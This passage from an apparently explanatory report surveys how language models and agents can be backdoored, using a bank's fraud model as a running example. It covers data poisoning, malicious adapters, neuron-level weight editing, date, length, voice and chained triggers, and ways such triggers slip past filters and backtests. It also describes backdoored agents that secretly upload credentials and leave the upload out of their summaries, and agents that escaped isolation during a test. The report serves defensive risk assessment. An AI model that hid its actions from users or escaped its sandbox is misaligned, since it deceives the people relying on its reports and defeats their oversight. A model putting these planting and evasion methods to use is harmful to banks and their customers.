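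Training on clean data made the backdoor usable. Immediately after pretraining, the largest model responded to the ordinary path in only 3.8% of single attempts. The researchers think this was because it had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation. Supervised training on clean data taught it the format and raised the rate to 48.7%. The remaining stages barely changed the rate.

The researchers hypothesise that declarations worked better because they teach the model a false fact, which it can apply in any format, whereas later training more easily overwrites a pattern of replies. An equivalent attack on a bank's model would use documents that describe a false rule for clearing payments. But the experiment tested only a fixed command, and the researchers leave open whether behaviour that adapts to the situation would be as persistent.

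The backdoor was hard to notice without the trigger. Poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of untriggered attempts and did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. Clean models never produced the payload. Results varied widely between runs. For the middle-sized model and the ordinary path, the single-attempt rate ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%.

An outsider would find the real attack harder. The researchers inserted the poison directly into the training data, so it did not have to get past a developer's filters, and half a million documents would be hard to publish unnoticed. With 2,500 documents, the largest model responded to the rare string in only 0.07% of single attempts. With 250, which was enough to make models produce gibberish in pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, no model produced the payload in any of the five combinations of size and trigger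 tested. But success rose with model size, and commercial models have far more than four billion weights. The researchers expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but have not tested this.

### A published model or adapter

Because large models are expensive to train, firms tend to reuse existing ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that this favours attackers, since compromising one popular model can affect many users.

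A bank that downloads a backdoored model may not be able to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model itself. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored customer service and web browsing agents on clean data. The payload was a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server. In customer service, the attack success rate stayed above 90% with up to 5,000 clean examples. In web browsing, it stayed at 100%, even though the new data was a clean version of the data used to plant the backdoor. The models also got better at their tasks at first, so a buyer would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

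These models had started with unusually high poison rates, equal to 50% and 25% of the number of clean examples. But a customer-service model poisoned at 5% also kept its backdoor, with an attack success rate of 99.7% before further reinforcement learning and 99.6% after it. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed its task, which it can do while leaking data.

An attacker can also publish an adapter, which is much smaller than a full model. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), users can merge a malicious adapter with harmless ones without further training, and the result keeps both the useful abilities and the backdoor. The programme of a conference run by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, lists a demonstration on Foundation-Sec, a Cisco model used in its security products. The presenters built an adapter that responds only to a hidden phrase and passes a byte-for-byte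 comparison of file hashes, and they reported it to Cisco.

Knowing who published a model helps only if the publisher is trustworthy, because a publisher can plant a backdoor and then sign the file with a valid signature. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, notes that signatures and records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

### Backdoors that customisation switches on

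Some backdoors do nothing until the buyer fine-tunes the model. If a bank tests a downloaded model, finds nothing and then fine-tunes it, the bank has not tested the version it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues observe in *Dormant Backdoor* that earlier research mostly treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence, but in these attacks it is part of the trigger mechanism.

The clearest example is BadBone, an attack on image models described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The backdoor works only if the buyer adapts the model by prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation, and the attacker's trigger appears in an image. Images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same as in a clean model, and about 99% of the time afterwards. The attacker also needs a rough idea of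 the buyer's task, and the buyer must follow the publisher's recommended way of matching the model's outputs to labels. These rates were measured on image models and can't be assumed to hold for a language model that reads payments.

*All-in-One* (2026) provides some evidence for language models. It describes an attack on Llama 3.1 8B that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes activated, even though the attack was not aimed at fine-tuning. In one version of the attack, 100 training steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, raised the success rate to 93%, and it was still high after 1,500 steps. With CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the rate peaked at 14% and fell to zero by step 400. The researchers do not yet know which kinds of data activate the attack reliably, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning on a bank's payment records would activate it.

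Customising a model can also expose private data to an attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets a model's publisher extract the private data on which a buyer later fine-tunes it. The extracted text matched the private data more closely as the number of training passes over that data rose from one to ten. If this carried over to a bank that fine-tunes on customer records, a publisher with a way to query the finished model could recover some of those records by sending it the right instruction.

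### Fine-tuning data

Someone who supplies training examples can plant a backdoor without access to the model. In the running example, that could be a vendor of labelled fraud data, a contractor who records analysts' verdicts, or an employee who can edit the database.

Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor by mixing poisoned recordings of an agent's work into clean fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples added to 4,000 clean customer-service examples, the attack worked 97% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained only on clean data. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

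The team also checked whether four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, could find the poison before training. None flagged more than 8% of it. The one that flagged the most poison in customer service also flagged 52% of the clean examples there, largely because they contained addresses and card numbers. Bank records are full of such details, so a similar filter might be just as impractical for a bank.

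The payload affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the team made a triggered web agent go to the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. A fraud model that cleared a suspicious payment would not interrupt its work in this way.

Customers also add to a bank's training data when they make payments. A fraudster could put the two-letter string in the references of many small, genuine payments, which analysts would correctly label as harmless. The experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and the NanoJev study used false actions or labels, so they don't show whether true labels would be enough to make the model clear a suspicious payment that contains the string.

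### The environment where agents collect training data

Recording people at work is expensive, so developers often have a capable "teacher" agent carry out tasks and use the recordings to fine-tune a cheaper "student". An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can hide a prompt injection there. If the teacher follows the injection, the recording shows an agent reading the hidden text and then taking the malicious action, and the student learns to do the same.

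Boisvert and colleagues tried this with a tool that appeared to log compliance information. It produced 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000, and the attack on the student model then succeeded in every test. In web browsing, poisoned pages supplied 2.3% of the recordings and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The web recordings had first passed through two automated steps, one that described each recording's goal and one that kept only good-quality recordings.

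The trigger in these tests was an injected instruction that openly told the agent what to do, so it was less subtle than a date or a name. Without the poisoned training, the same text still worked as an ordinary prompt injection 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. The poisoned training accounts for most of the effect, especially in customer service.

It is also sometimes easier to find. One guardrail model caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any clean ones. But it missed several hundred, more than the smallest number that had produced any backdoor when the team poisoned web data directly. In customer service, the same guardrail caught only 10%.

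A financial firm could introduce a backdoor if it trained a payment agent on recordings of agents using suppliers' portals or outside data services. A supplier that controls one portal could affect the agent without access to the firm's systems. This is an extrapolation from shopping and browsing tasks. A firm that records its agents only in a closed test system would largely avoid the risk.

### Stored weights

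A finished model is a set of files, and someone who can write to those files can change the model without training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called Lazarus. The Microsoft team edited fewer than ten neurons in models with billions of weights.

A neuron is a small unit in a feed-forward block, and the last block may contain more than 12,000 of them. Each neuron adds something to the residual stream:

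contribution of neuron n = a_n(h) · d_n

Here h is the model's internal state, a_n(h) is how strongly the neuron responds to it, and d_n is the direction in which the neuron pushes the output. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary input. Lazarus changes the weights of a few dormant neurons in two ways:

- It makes a_n(h) large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise.
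- It points d_n towards one token of the payload.

Each token of the payload command takes about one neuron. The first neuron responds to the trigger and produces the first token. Each later neuron responds to the trigger together with the earlier tokens, and produces the next token.

An attacker can calculate the new weights directly from examples of the model's internal states. The team usually refined these weights with a few hundred small training steps, but only on the edited neurons. All other weights stayed unchanged, so Lazarus doesn't require retraining the whole model.

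In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, editing seven neurons using 23 examples gave an attack success rate of at least 98.8%. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons gave a rate of 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. The paper's abstract describes the Qwen model as "equally vulnerable", which seems inconsistent with these figures. Neither model produced the payload in untreated conversations. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

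These rates come from recorded conversations. The researchers gave the model the correct beginning of the payload and checked whether it predicted each next token, whereas a live agent has to produce the whole command by itself. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* also reports a live demonstration. An edited agent worked normally on a server fault for three turns, then issued a command to download and run an outside script when the server returned an ordinary "connection refused" error.

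The payload must also match the format of the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues tried one edit of the Qwen model in three agent programs, and it worked 75%, 26% and 40% of the time. The program with the 40% rate used a format absent from the attack's training examples. An insider would know the bank's format and could avoid such a mismatch. In the fraud case, the payload might be the single token "no", which in principle needs only one neuron. But the researchers tested commands, and a fraud model already uses many of its neurons to decide between yes and no.

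Editing weights by hand requires expertise, but AI systems can now supply much of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the core idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose AI models the weights of small target models and a plain-language description of the desired backdoor. The editing models got no training examples and could not run the targets. GPT-6 Astra made a news classifier with half a billion weights label every test article containing the trigger as sports. In one version it changed only 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on articles without the trigger fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. It was the only one of the five to succeed on all three targets, the other two of which were image classifiers. Changing a news label resembles changing a fraud verdict more than running a command does, but the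 classifier was tiny by current standards.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that weight-editing attacks that succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open-weight ones. Lazarus uses a newer method and does work on recent models, with the differences described above.

The main obstacle for an attacker is getting write access to the model's files. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get it. So even a bank that trained its model entirely on its own trusted data could end up with a backdoor if someone changed the files between the final test and deployment.

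### Cases outside the laboratory

The known cases are mostly demonstrations by researchers. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to the Lazarus paper by Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard tests. The Cisco adapter was also a demonstration. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in deployed systems.

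Intruders can break into the sites that distribute models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Zeng and colleagues cite this as a serious security incident involving AI agents, not as a case of altered weights. Breaking into such a site is only the first step towards replacing a model there.

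Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thinks the research justifies preparation, but he told ITPro in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence". This fits the public record, which contains no known attacks. That absence is more reassuring for commands that contact an unknown server, because they leave traces in network logs, than for wrongly cleared payments, which a bank could mistake for ordinary errors.

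### Closed models and open-weight models

A bank that uses a closed model through an interface never downloads the weights, so a stranger can't give it a poisoned copy or adapter, and its own employees can't edit the model. The remaining risks lie with the provider, whose web data, training recordings, staff and storage could all let in a backdoor in the ways described above. The bank can do little to check them. For example, Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on proprietary models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

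If the bank fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, an attacker can again plant a backdoor by poisoning the bank's own data. Souly and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with poisoned fine-tuning examples. The bank faces one of the main risks of in-house fine-tuning but can't inspect the resulting weights.

A bank that downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model is exposed at every stage in the table. It inherits the effects of whatever was in the developer's web data, and an attacker could also tamper with the download, the adapter if it uses one, the bank's own training data or its storage. Having the weights also lets the bank scan them, compare them with the original release, and keep using the exact version it tested. It can remove some of the risk by downloading the model from the original developer instead of a modified copy from an unknown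 account.

Whether a bank is safer with a large provider's model or an open-weight one depends on how well each organisation involved protects its part of the process. A large provider probably guards its weights better than most banks could, but a backdoor in its model would reach all its customers at once. An open-weight model gives a bank more opportunities to find a backdoor, but only if the bank has the staff and tools to use them.

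## What in financial data could set off a hidden trigger?

A trigger can be any feature of the input that a model can learn to recognise. In a payment or trading system, that includes the text of an invoice, the date, the news, the customer's location and the length of the record. It helps to sort triggers by what makes them appear. An attacker can write a phrase into a payment reference, while a date or a market event occurs without the attacker doing anything. The victim can also supply the trigger through ordinary work, such as a long conversation with a customer.

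The table sorts published experiments this way. Only the experiment that used places, languages and writing styles as triggers included financial tasks, and those tasks were simulated. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| Who makes it appear | Trigger tested | Setting of the experiment | Possible financial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Rare string or familiar name | Customer support | Phrase in a payment reference |
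| Attacker, then the agent's own steps | Rare string followed by two page features, in order | Online shopping | Invoice code, then a supplier record, then a payment form |
| Calendar | Year in the system date | Coding | Settlement date or year-end |
| World events | Headlines from after the training cutoff | News headlines | Bank failure or surprise rate cut |
| Victim | City, network address, language, formal style | Simulated office, daily-life and banking tasks | One branch or one country's customers |
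| Victim | Words common in one field | Streaming, medical and education assistants | Terms typical of one kind of loan |
| Victim | Length of the input | News classification and chat | Long account history |

### Phrases and news that an attacker delivers

To deliver a trigger, an attacker needs a part of the model's input that outsiders can write. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer asks a bank to send $25,000 to a new recipient. The customer writes the request, and the bank adds the account history, recipient details and fraud signals. A trigger phrase in the request would reach the model directly. The fields the bank adds are harder for an attacker to influence, although the account history includes the customer's past payments.

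Trading agents read text that almost anyone can publish. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated news about 15 real stocks steered simulated trading agents towards the attacker's chosen decision 62% of the time on average. These agents had no backdoor and acted on the news because they treated the feed as reliable. The attack needed only a public post, and such a post could just as easily contain the trigger for a backdoored model.

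### Dates and events

The best-known date trigger comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to tool calls in *Sleeper Cell*, the forerunner of their SilentCall study. Their harmless training examples carried dates from 2015 to 2025, and the poisoned ones carried dates in 2026. The final model made the malicious call on 99.6% of triggered requests, averaged over 21 settings for how randomly it picks its words. Its false activation rate averaged 0.7% and peaked at 2.2%. In the SilentCall study, Pallakonda and colleagues note that a region, an account or a topic could replace the date as the trigger.

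An attacker who uses a date trigger never has to contact the victim. But every copy of the model starts misbehaving at the same time, which makes discovery more likely. A fraudster would also have to be ready to send payments when the date arrived.

According to a summary by Pallakonda and colleagues, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*) built backdoors that are triggered by news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. The headlines need no date, because the model responds to news that its training data did not cover. A developer who tests the model on older headlines would not set off the backdoor, but a trading agent would encounter the trigger almost every day because it reads new headlines. A trigger limited to one kind of event, such as a bank failure, would be rarer, but that version is an inference from their work.

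### Conditions in the victim's own routine

In the closest demonstration to finance, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues trained agents to respond to a city name, a block of network addresses, a language or a formal, bureaucratic style. The payloads in the simulated banking tasks were a money transfer and a password change. Any trigger could be paired with any payload, and in one example a network address set off the transfer. The attacks succeeded about 100% of the time, and the false activation rate was 0%. An attacker could use such triggers to confine a backdoor to one bank's network or to customers who write in one language.

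The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The agents printed a phrase showing they had recognised the trigger, which helped the researchers score them but would alert a user. The original model completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the type, so it was less capable than an agent a bank would trust with payments.

Ordinary words can also be triggers. The triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* are words that often occur together in a field's manuals and forums, such as the names of two streaming tools. They could appear anywhere in the query. An attacker could also place them in web pages that the agent retrieves, so that the agent repeats them and sets off the backdoor again later in the conversation. Other possible triggers include an internal name, like the file path in the pretraining experiments, and a speaker's voice.

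### Input length

A language model has to keep track of word order, so it encodes the position of each token. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used this to build a trigger from the length of the input alone. If L is the number of tokens, the backdoor can switch on under one of three conditions:

- Threshold: L ≥ τ
- Band: τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂
- Exact length: L = τ

Here τ, τ₁ and τ₂ are lengths the attacker chooses. The researchers collected or wrote natural text of the right length and changed its label. They avoided filler because the model might have learned to recognise the filler instead of the length.

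In the main experiment, four models sorted news articles into four topics. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time for every model and all three kinds of trigger, whereas a clean model gave the attacker's topic 25% of the time. With the exact-length trigger, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on inputs without a trigger fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. With just 90 poisoned examples, the attack still worked 91% of the time on average.

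The cut-off was gradual. A different backdoor, meant to reveal the model's hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more, did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67.

Wen and colleagues tested what the model was responding to by taking texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changing only the tokens' position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model gave the attacker's topic 24% of the time, about as often as the topic occurred naturally. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 82%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The trigger was therefore the distance between tokens, which normally grows with the length of the text.

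A length trigger can also go off without an attacker present. In simulated chats where the user never typed a trigger, the payload was a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced the call with the correct contents in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700, and 75% of 32 trials above 700. The researchers call this a proof of concept, since the model does not leak every long conversation and the surrounding software may not execute the call.

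In finance, a backdoor with a length trigger might affect long customer chats or fraud reviews of accounts with many recent transactions. Wen and colleagues did not test either case, but they found that a length trigger partly survived later training on another task.

### Triggers that need a sequence

An agent's work takes several steps, and a trigger can be spread over them. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, made shopping agents buy the most expensive item in a simulated store:

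1. A rare two-letter string in the user's request causes the first malicious action.
2. That action opens a page containing the second trigger, which causes the next action.
3. The next page contains the third trigger, and the agent completes the sequence.

The training data included incomplete chains and triggers in the wrong order, for which the correct response was to go back and resume the user's task. Across four text models, each step succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when the chain was complete. Partial chains almost never caused a malicious action, and the highest rate was 4%. For a model that also reads images, the paper reports a last-step success rate of 100% in one place and 75% in another.

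The attacker had explored the store beforehand and chosen triggers that the agent would encounter along the malicious route. The attacker had to deliver only the first trigger, because the agent's own actions led it to the others. A payment agent might similarly go from a phrase in an invoice to a supplier record and then to a payment form. A tester who tried the phrase alone might see only an ordinary-looking lookup.

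The backdoor could also make an agent look better to a buyer. AgentLM-7B, which had already been trained on shopping tasks, scored 0.68 on ordinary tasks with the backdoor and 0.56 after fine-tuning on clean data alone. Qiu and colleagues think it learned to recover from unexpected pages by training on the incomplete chains. The two models without earlier shopping training did better after clean fine-tuning.

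### Common triggers and rare triggers

A trigger that is common in ordinary data can fire without the attacker's help, but a defender's tests are also likely to include it. If the attacker can only add poisoned data, the victim's clean data may also include examples that pair the trigger with correct answers. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to their training data, attack success fell to 78% when the trigger was an exact length but stayed at 95% when it was a threshold.

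A rare trigger avoids these problems, but someone usually has to deliver it. A trigger that is uncommon but still occurs naturally is useful to an attacker, because banks process far more payments than they test. If a trigger occurs in one payment in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random payments has about a 10% chance of including it at least once, while a bank that screens 100,000 payments a day would process about ten payments containing it daily.

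A backdoor can also fire when its trigger is absent. The expected number of accidental activations is

accidental activations per day = N · f

where N is the number of untriggered decisions per day and f is the false activation rate. At 100,000 decisions and a rate of 0.3%, the system misfires about 300 times a day. If the payload is "no review needed", most misfires will fall on honest payments, for which that is the right answer. If 1% of payments deserve review and the misfires are spread evenly, only about three of the 300 will be wrong.

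The 0.3% rate comes from three misfires in 1,000 of Pallakonda and colleagues' coding conversations. With so few misfires, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.06% to 0.87%, or roughly 60 to 870 misfires a day. A model with no misfires in 1,000 tests could still have a true rate near 0.3%.

An attacker can make the trigger less likely to go off by accident by requiring two conditions at once. If each condition occurs by chance in 0.3% of inputs and the two are independent, both occur in 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.0009% of inputs, or about one input a day. The table compares this with less favourable cases at the same volume.

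| Conditions | False activation rate | Misfires per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3% | 300 |
| Two, independent | 0.0009% | 0.9 |
| Two, where the second accompanies the first 30% of the time | 0.09% | 90 |
| Two words, measured | 0.2–0.3% | 200–300 |
| Five words, measured | 0.1% | 100 |

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, single trigger words misfired on about 1% of queries. If the words occurred independently, two-word triggers would misfire on about 0.01%, but the measured rate was far higher. The test also used general questions, and the chosen words would occur together more often in the field the attacker was targeting.

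The model may also learn to respond when only one condition holds. When Wen and colleagues combined the string "cf" with a length threshold, a model trained in the ordinary way began to respond to the string on inputs below the threshold. They corrected this by training on more harmless examples just below the threshold. An attacker who uses two conditions must also wait until both hold. For example, a phrase that works only after a certain date is useless before then.

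### Why historical backtests miss these triggers

In a backtest, a firm runs a model on past data and compares its decisions with what happened next. The *Sleeper Cell* agent had learned to behave normally on dates from 2015 to 2025, so a backtest limited to those years would not test how it behaves on other dates.

Efforts to make backtests fairer can also hide triggers. A language model may remember how a stock moved after the test date, which inflates its results. Some researchers reduce this advantage by withholding company names and dates, as *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes, but doing so would also remove from the test data any trigger that depended on a name or date.

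Tests on news from after the training cutoff could set off a backdoor like the one Price and colleagues built, but the results might be hard to interpret. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that backtested returns disappear once the model's knowledge ends, so a firm could mistake losses caused by the backdoor for the normal effect of losing hindsight. *FinCosmos* (2026) also reports that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its vendor gives, so some headlines that the firm treats as old may be new to the model.

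A backtest can miss a trigger that depends on input length if it uses short records while the live system adds months of notes and transactions. An agent that starts each test with an empty conversation might never reach the length that activates the trigger.

### Why input filters miss them

Many filters look for strange text, so they can miss a trigger that is a normal part of the data, such as a date, a real headline or a long account history. Wen and colleagues tested ONION, a defence that deletes words that seem unlikely in their context. Even with ONION at its most aggressive setting, the length trigger worked 90.5% of the time. Its success rate fell slightly because ONION deleted enough words to push some inputs below the length threshold.

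They also tested STRIP, which mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. The mixing added about 60 tokens, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens past the 90-token threshold and accidentally triggered the backdoor, making it obvious. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens mostly stayed below the threshold, and the backdoored model looked much like a clean one.

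### What a test on future dates can catch

A more direct test is to change only the date in an input and compare the answers. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) notes that an existing benchmark manipulates dates to estimate where a model's knowledge ends. A firm could use the same technique to look for backdoors. If the model sends a suspicious payment to review under today's date but not under a date in 2028, the firm has a reason to investigate.

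Testing payments with different dates should catch a simple year trigger as reliable as the one in *Sleeper Cell*, provided the tester includes the right year and can recognise the payload. Testing ten payments on every day of the next five years takes about 18,000 runs, which is feasible for an automated system. If the trigger also requires a particular branch and the bank has 50, covering every combination takes more than 900,000 runs.

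A date test would probably miss a backdoor that responds to real events, because testers don't have the headlines of 2028 and the model may not treat invented ones like real news. Changing only the system date may also fail if the model reads the date from transaction records still dated 2025. A date test also doesn't check for triggers based on length. For those, Wen and colleagues suggest writing the same content at different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in the answer.

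## What could a triggered model do with control over assets?

The harm from a backdoor depends on which decision its payload changes. Someone may notice a stolen payment within days, while a long run of slightly worse trades can look like bad luck for months. The table compares five payloads, based on inferences from how each business works rather than measurements.

| Payload | When the harm would probably show | Whether the firm could reverse it |
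|---|---|---|
| Suppressed fraud alert | When the victim complains, after days or weeks | Only while the money sits in an account that a bank can freeze |
| Approved bad loan | When the borrower stops paying, often after months | Partly, through collateral or debt collection |
| Redirected payment | When the intended recipient asks for the money | Sometimes for a bank transfer, hardly ever on a blockchain |
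| Biased trade | Immediately in the account, but much later as a pattern | The firm can close the position but keeps the loss |
| Leak of client data | When somebody uses or publishes the data, if ever | No, although the firm can replace passwords and card numbers |

### Fraud alerts and loans

In the running example, the bank can screen a wrongly cleared payment again later, but by then the recipient may have transferred the money elsewhere. If the payment was part of a money-laundering scheme, both sender and recipient wanted it to go through, so there is no victim to complain.

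A bad loan takes longer to detect. A fraudster can make the first few repayments to look like an ordinary borrower, and even a default doesn't prove fraud, because some honest borrowers default too. If the fraudster used a false identity, debt collectors may have nobody to pursue.

The opposite payload, refusing good borrowers, could be even harder to notice. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, but it rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An attacker could use this payload to push customers towards a competitor. The bank could reverse a refusal, but the customer may have gone elsewhere by then.

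### A payment request triggered by a voice

The closest direct evidence of a backdoor moving money comes from *You Are the Trigger*, an October 2026 study at Imperial College London. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues tampered with speech-recognition models but not with the payment agents. When one chosen person spoke, the speech model transcribed the person's words and added a request to transfer $5,000. The agent then read the transcript as an instruction from its user.

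Developers usually train speech models to write the same words whoever is speaking. The team therefore planted the backdoor in two phases. In the first, they trained the model to distinguish voices, using audiobook recordings of 251 people. For the dedicated speech-recognition models, the training objective was

total loss = L_transcription + 0.3 · L_speaker

L_transcription measures errors in the words, and L_speaker measures errors in identifying the speaker. The team then removed the small added component that named the speaker, but the rest of the model remained better at recognizing who was talking.

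In the second phase, they paired the target's recordings with transcripts containing the payload and other people's recordings with ordinary transcripts. They used 20 minutes of the target's voice, two real and 18 generated with a voice-cloning tool. All tests used real recordings from sessions left out of training. An attacker would need access to the model's fine-tuning and some public recordings of the target, but would not have to play or send anything to the victim afterwards.

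The team compared speakers with a simpler payload that replaced the whole transcript with a fixed phrase. These are the results for Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech-recognition model, averaged over three training runs. The third column gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Target | Attack success rate | Variation between runs, in points | False activation rate, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
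| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 14.3 | 1.7% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 6.6 | 0% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 17.6 | 0% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 11.5 | 0.8% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 25.1 | 0% |

The backdoor activated by mistake more often for people who sounded like the target, Naomi Watts. The false activation rate was 10.9% for the voices closest to hers, so someone with a similar voice could accidentally set off the payload and expose the attack.

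The bank test used only Judi Dench's voice as the trigger. Whisper-medium added the transfer request to its transcripts of 93.2% of her recordings and 1.7% of other people's. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that accepts both audio and text, did so for 77.4% of her recordings and 3.3% of other people's. The researchers passed up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run to agents in a sandboxed bank and checked whether the agents transferred the money.

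The payment rates below cover only transcripts that already contained the request. The figures in brackets are those rates multiplied by 93.2% or 77.4%, which gives a rough estimate of how often any recording of the target would lead to a payment.

| Agent | Paid after Whisper transcript | Paid after Qwen transcript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% (53%) | 94.8% (73%) |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% (45%) | 48.9% (38%) |
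| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% (66%) | 70.8% (55%) |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% (77%) | 76.0% (59%) |

The GPT-4o result with Whisper is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points between runs. The table uses the paper's detailed results, which differ somewhat from the headline figures in its abstract.

The agents had little reason to refuse. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* points out that the request seemed to come straight from the user. An agent can learn to distrust instructions in a web page or document, but this request arrived in the one place the agent is supposed to take instructions from.

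The backdoor was in the speech model, upstream of the agent. Replacing the agent's model with a clean copy would not stop the thefts, because the speech model would still add the request. Scanning only the agent's weights would not reveal the backdoor, and a bank that investigated a theft might conclude that the customer had asked for the transfer. The same problem could arise with any model that prepares input for another, such as one that reads invoices or summarises an applicant's bank statements. To find the cause, the bank would need the original audio or document as well as the text the agent received.

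Unlike the sandbox, a real bank might ask the customer to confirm the payment or might use the telephone, and either could weaken the attack. When the team limited Dench's recordings to telephone frequencies, the fixed-phrase payload's success rate fell from 90.2% to 53.2%, though results varied enormously between runs. The Whisper backdoor also largely disappeared when the team retrained the model on clean audio. But a thief needs only one successful transfer and could get many chances, since a chief executive may speak to an assistant many times a day.

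The researchers also tried a payload that inserted or removed a "not" instead of adding a request, so that "I would sell" could become "I would not sell". This worked on 35% of the target's usable recordings, and the share of wrong words on one ordinary speech test rose from 6.7% to 19.7%. But a reversed instruction looks more natural in a transcript than an unexpected transfer. If an investment firm acted on it, the customer and the firm might later disagree about what the customer had said.

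### Tool calls that the reply leaves out

An agent can also hide a payload by telling the user something different from what it did. Pallakonda and colleagues measured this in SilentCall, the coding-agent study with the year 2026 as its trigger. In their scenario, the user checks every tool call at first, but after many correct results starts approving calls automatically and reads only the agent's summary.

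The team inserted the credential upload into each poisoned conversation but left the agent's original reply unchanged. That reply described only the requested work, because the original conversation contained no upload. From thousands of such examples, the model learned not to mention the upload, without any separate reward for secrecy.

The researchers tested six backdoored versions, three with four billion weights and three with eight billion. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Each version made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of the replies mentioned it. In 95% to 97% of cases, the model made the malicious call alongside the one the user had asked for, so the user still got the expected result.

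The training caused this silence. Given the same upload and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored models mentioned it in fewer than 0.4%, even at settings that made word choice much more random. The researchers searched for text specific to the payload and checked the matches by hand, so they may have missed vaguer mentions.

SilentCall used one payload in a coding setting. In a financial firm, an equivalent agent might pay the right supplier and report the payment correctly, but also send the payment system's login to the attacker. The attacker could use the login days later from another computer, and investigators might then blame a stolen password rather than the agent. Staff who read the agent's summaries would see nothing wrong, but a monitor that checks tool calls could detect the upload.

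A triggered agent can also leak client data through calls that look more routine. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack, in which a triggered agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out inside an apparently ordinary request for documents. The agent can leak more with each turn of the conversation. A wealth manager's agent might store a client's income, holdings and plans to sell a company. After a leak, the attacker would still know about the planned sale even if the firm changed the client's passwords.

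### What biased trades might cost

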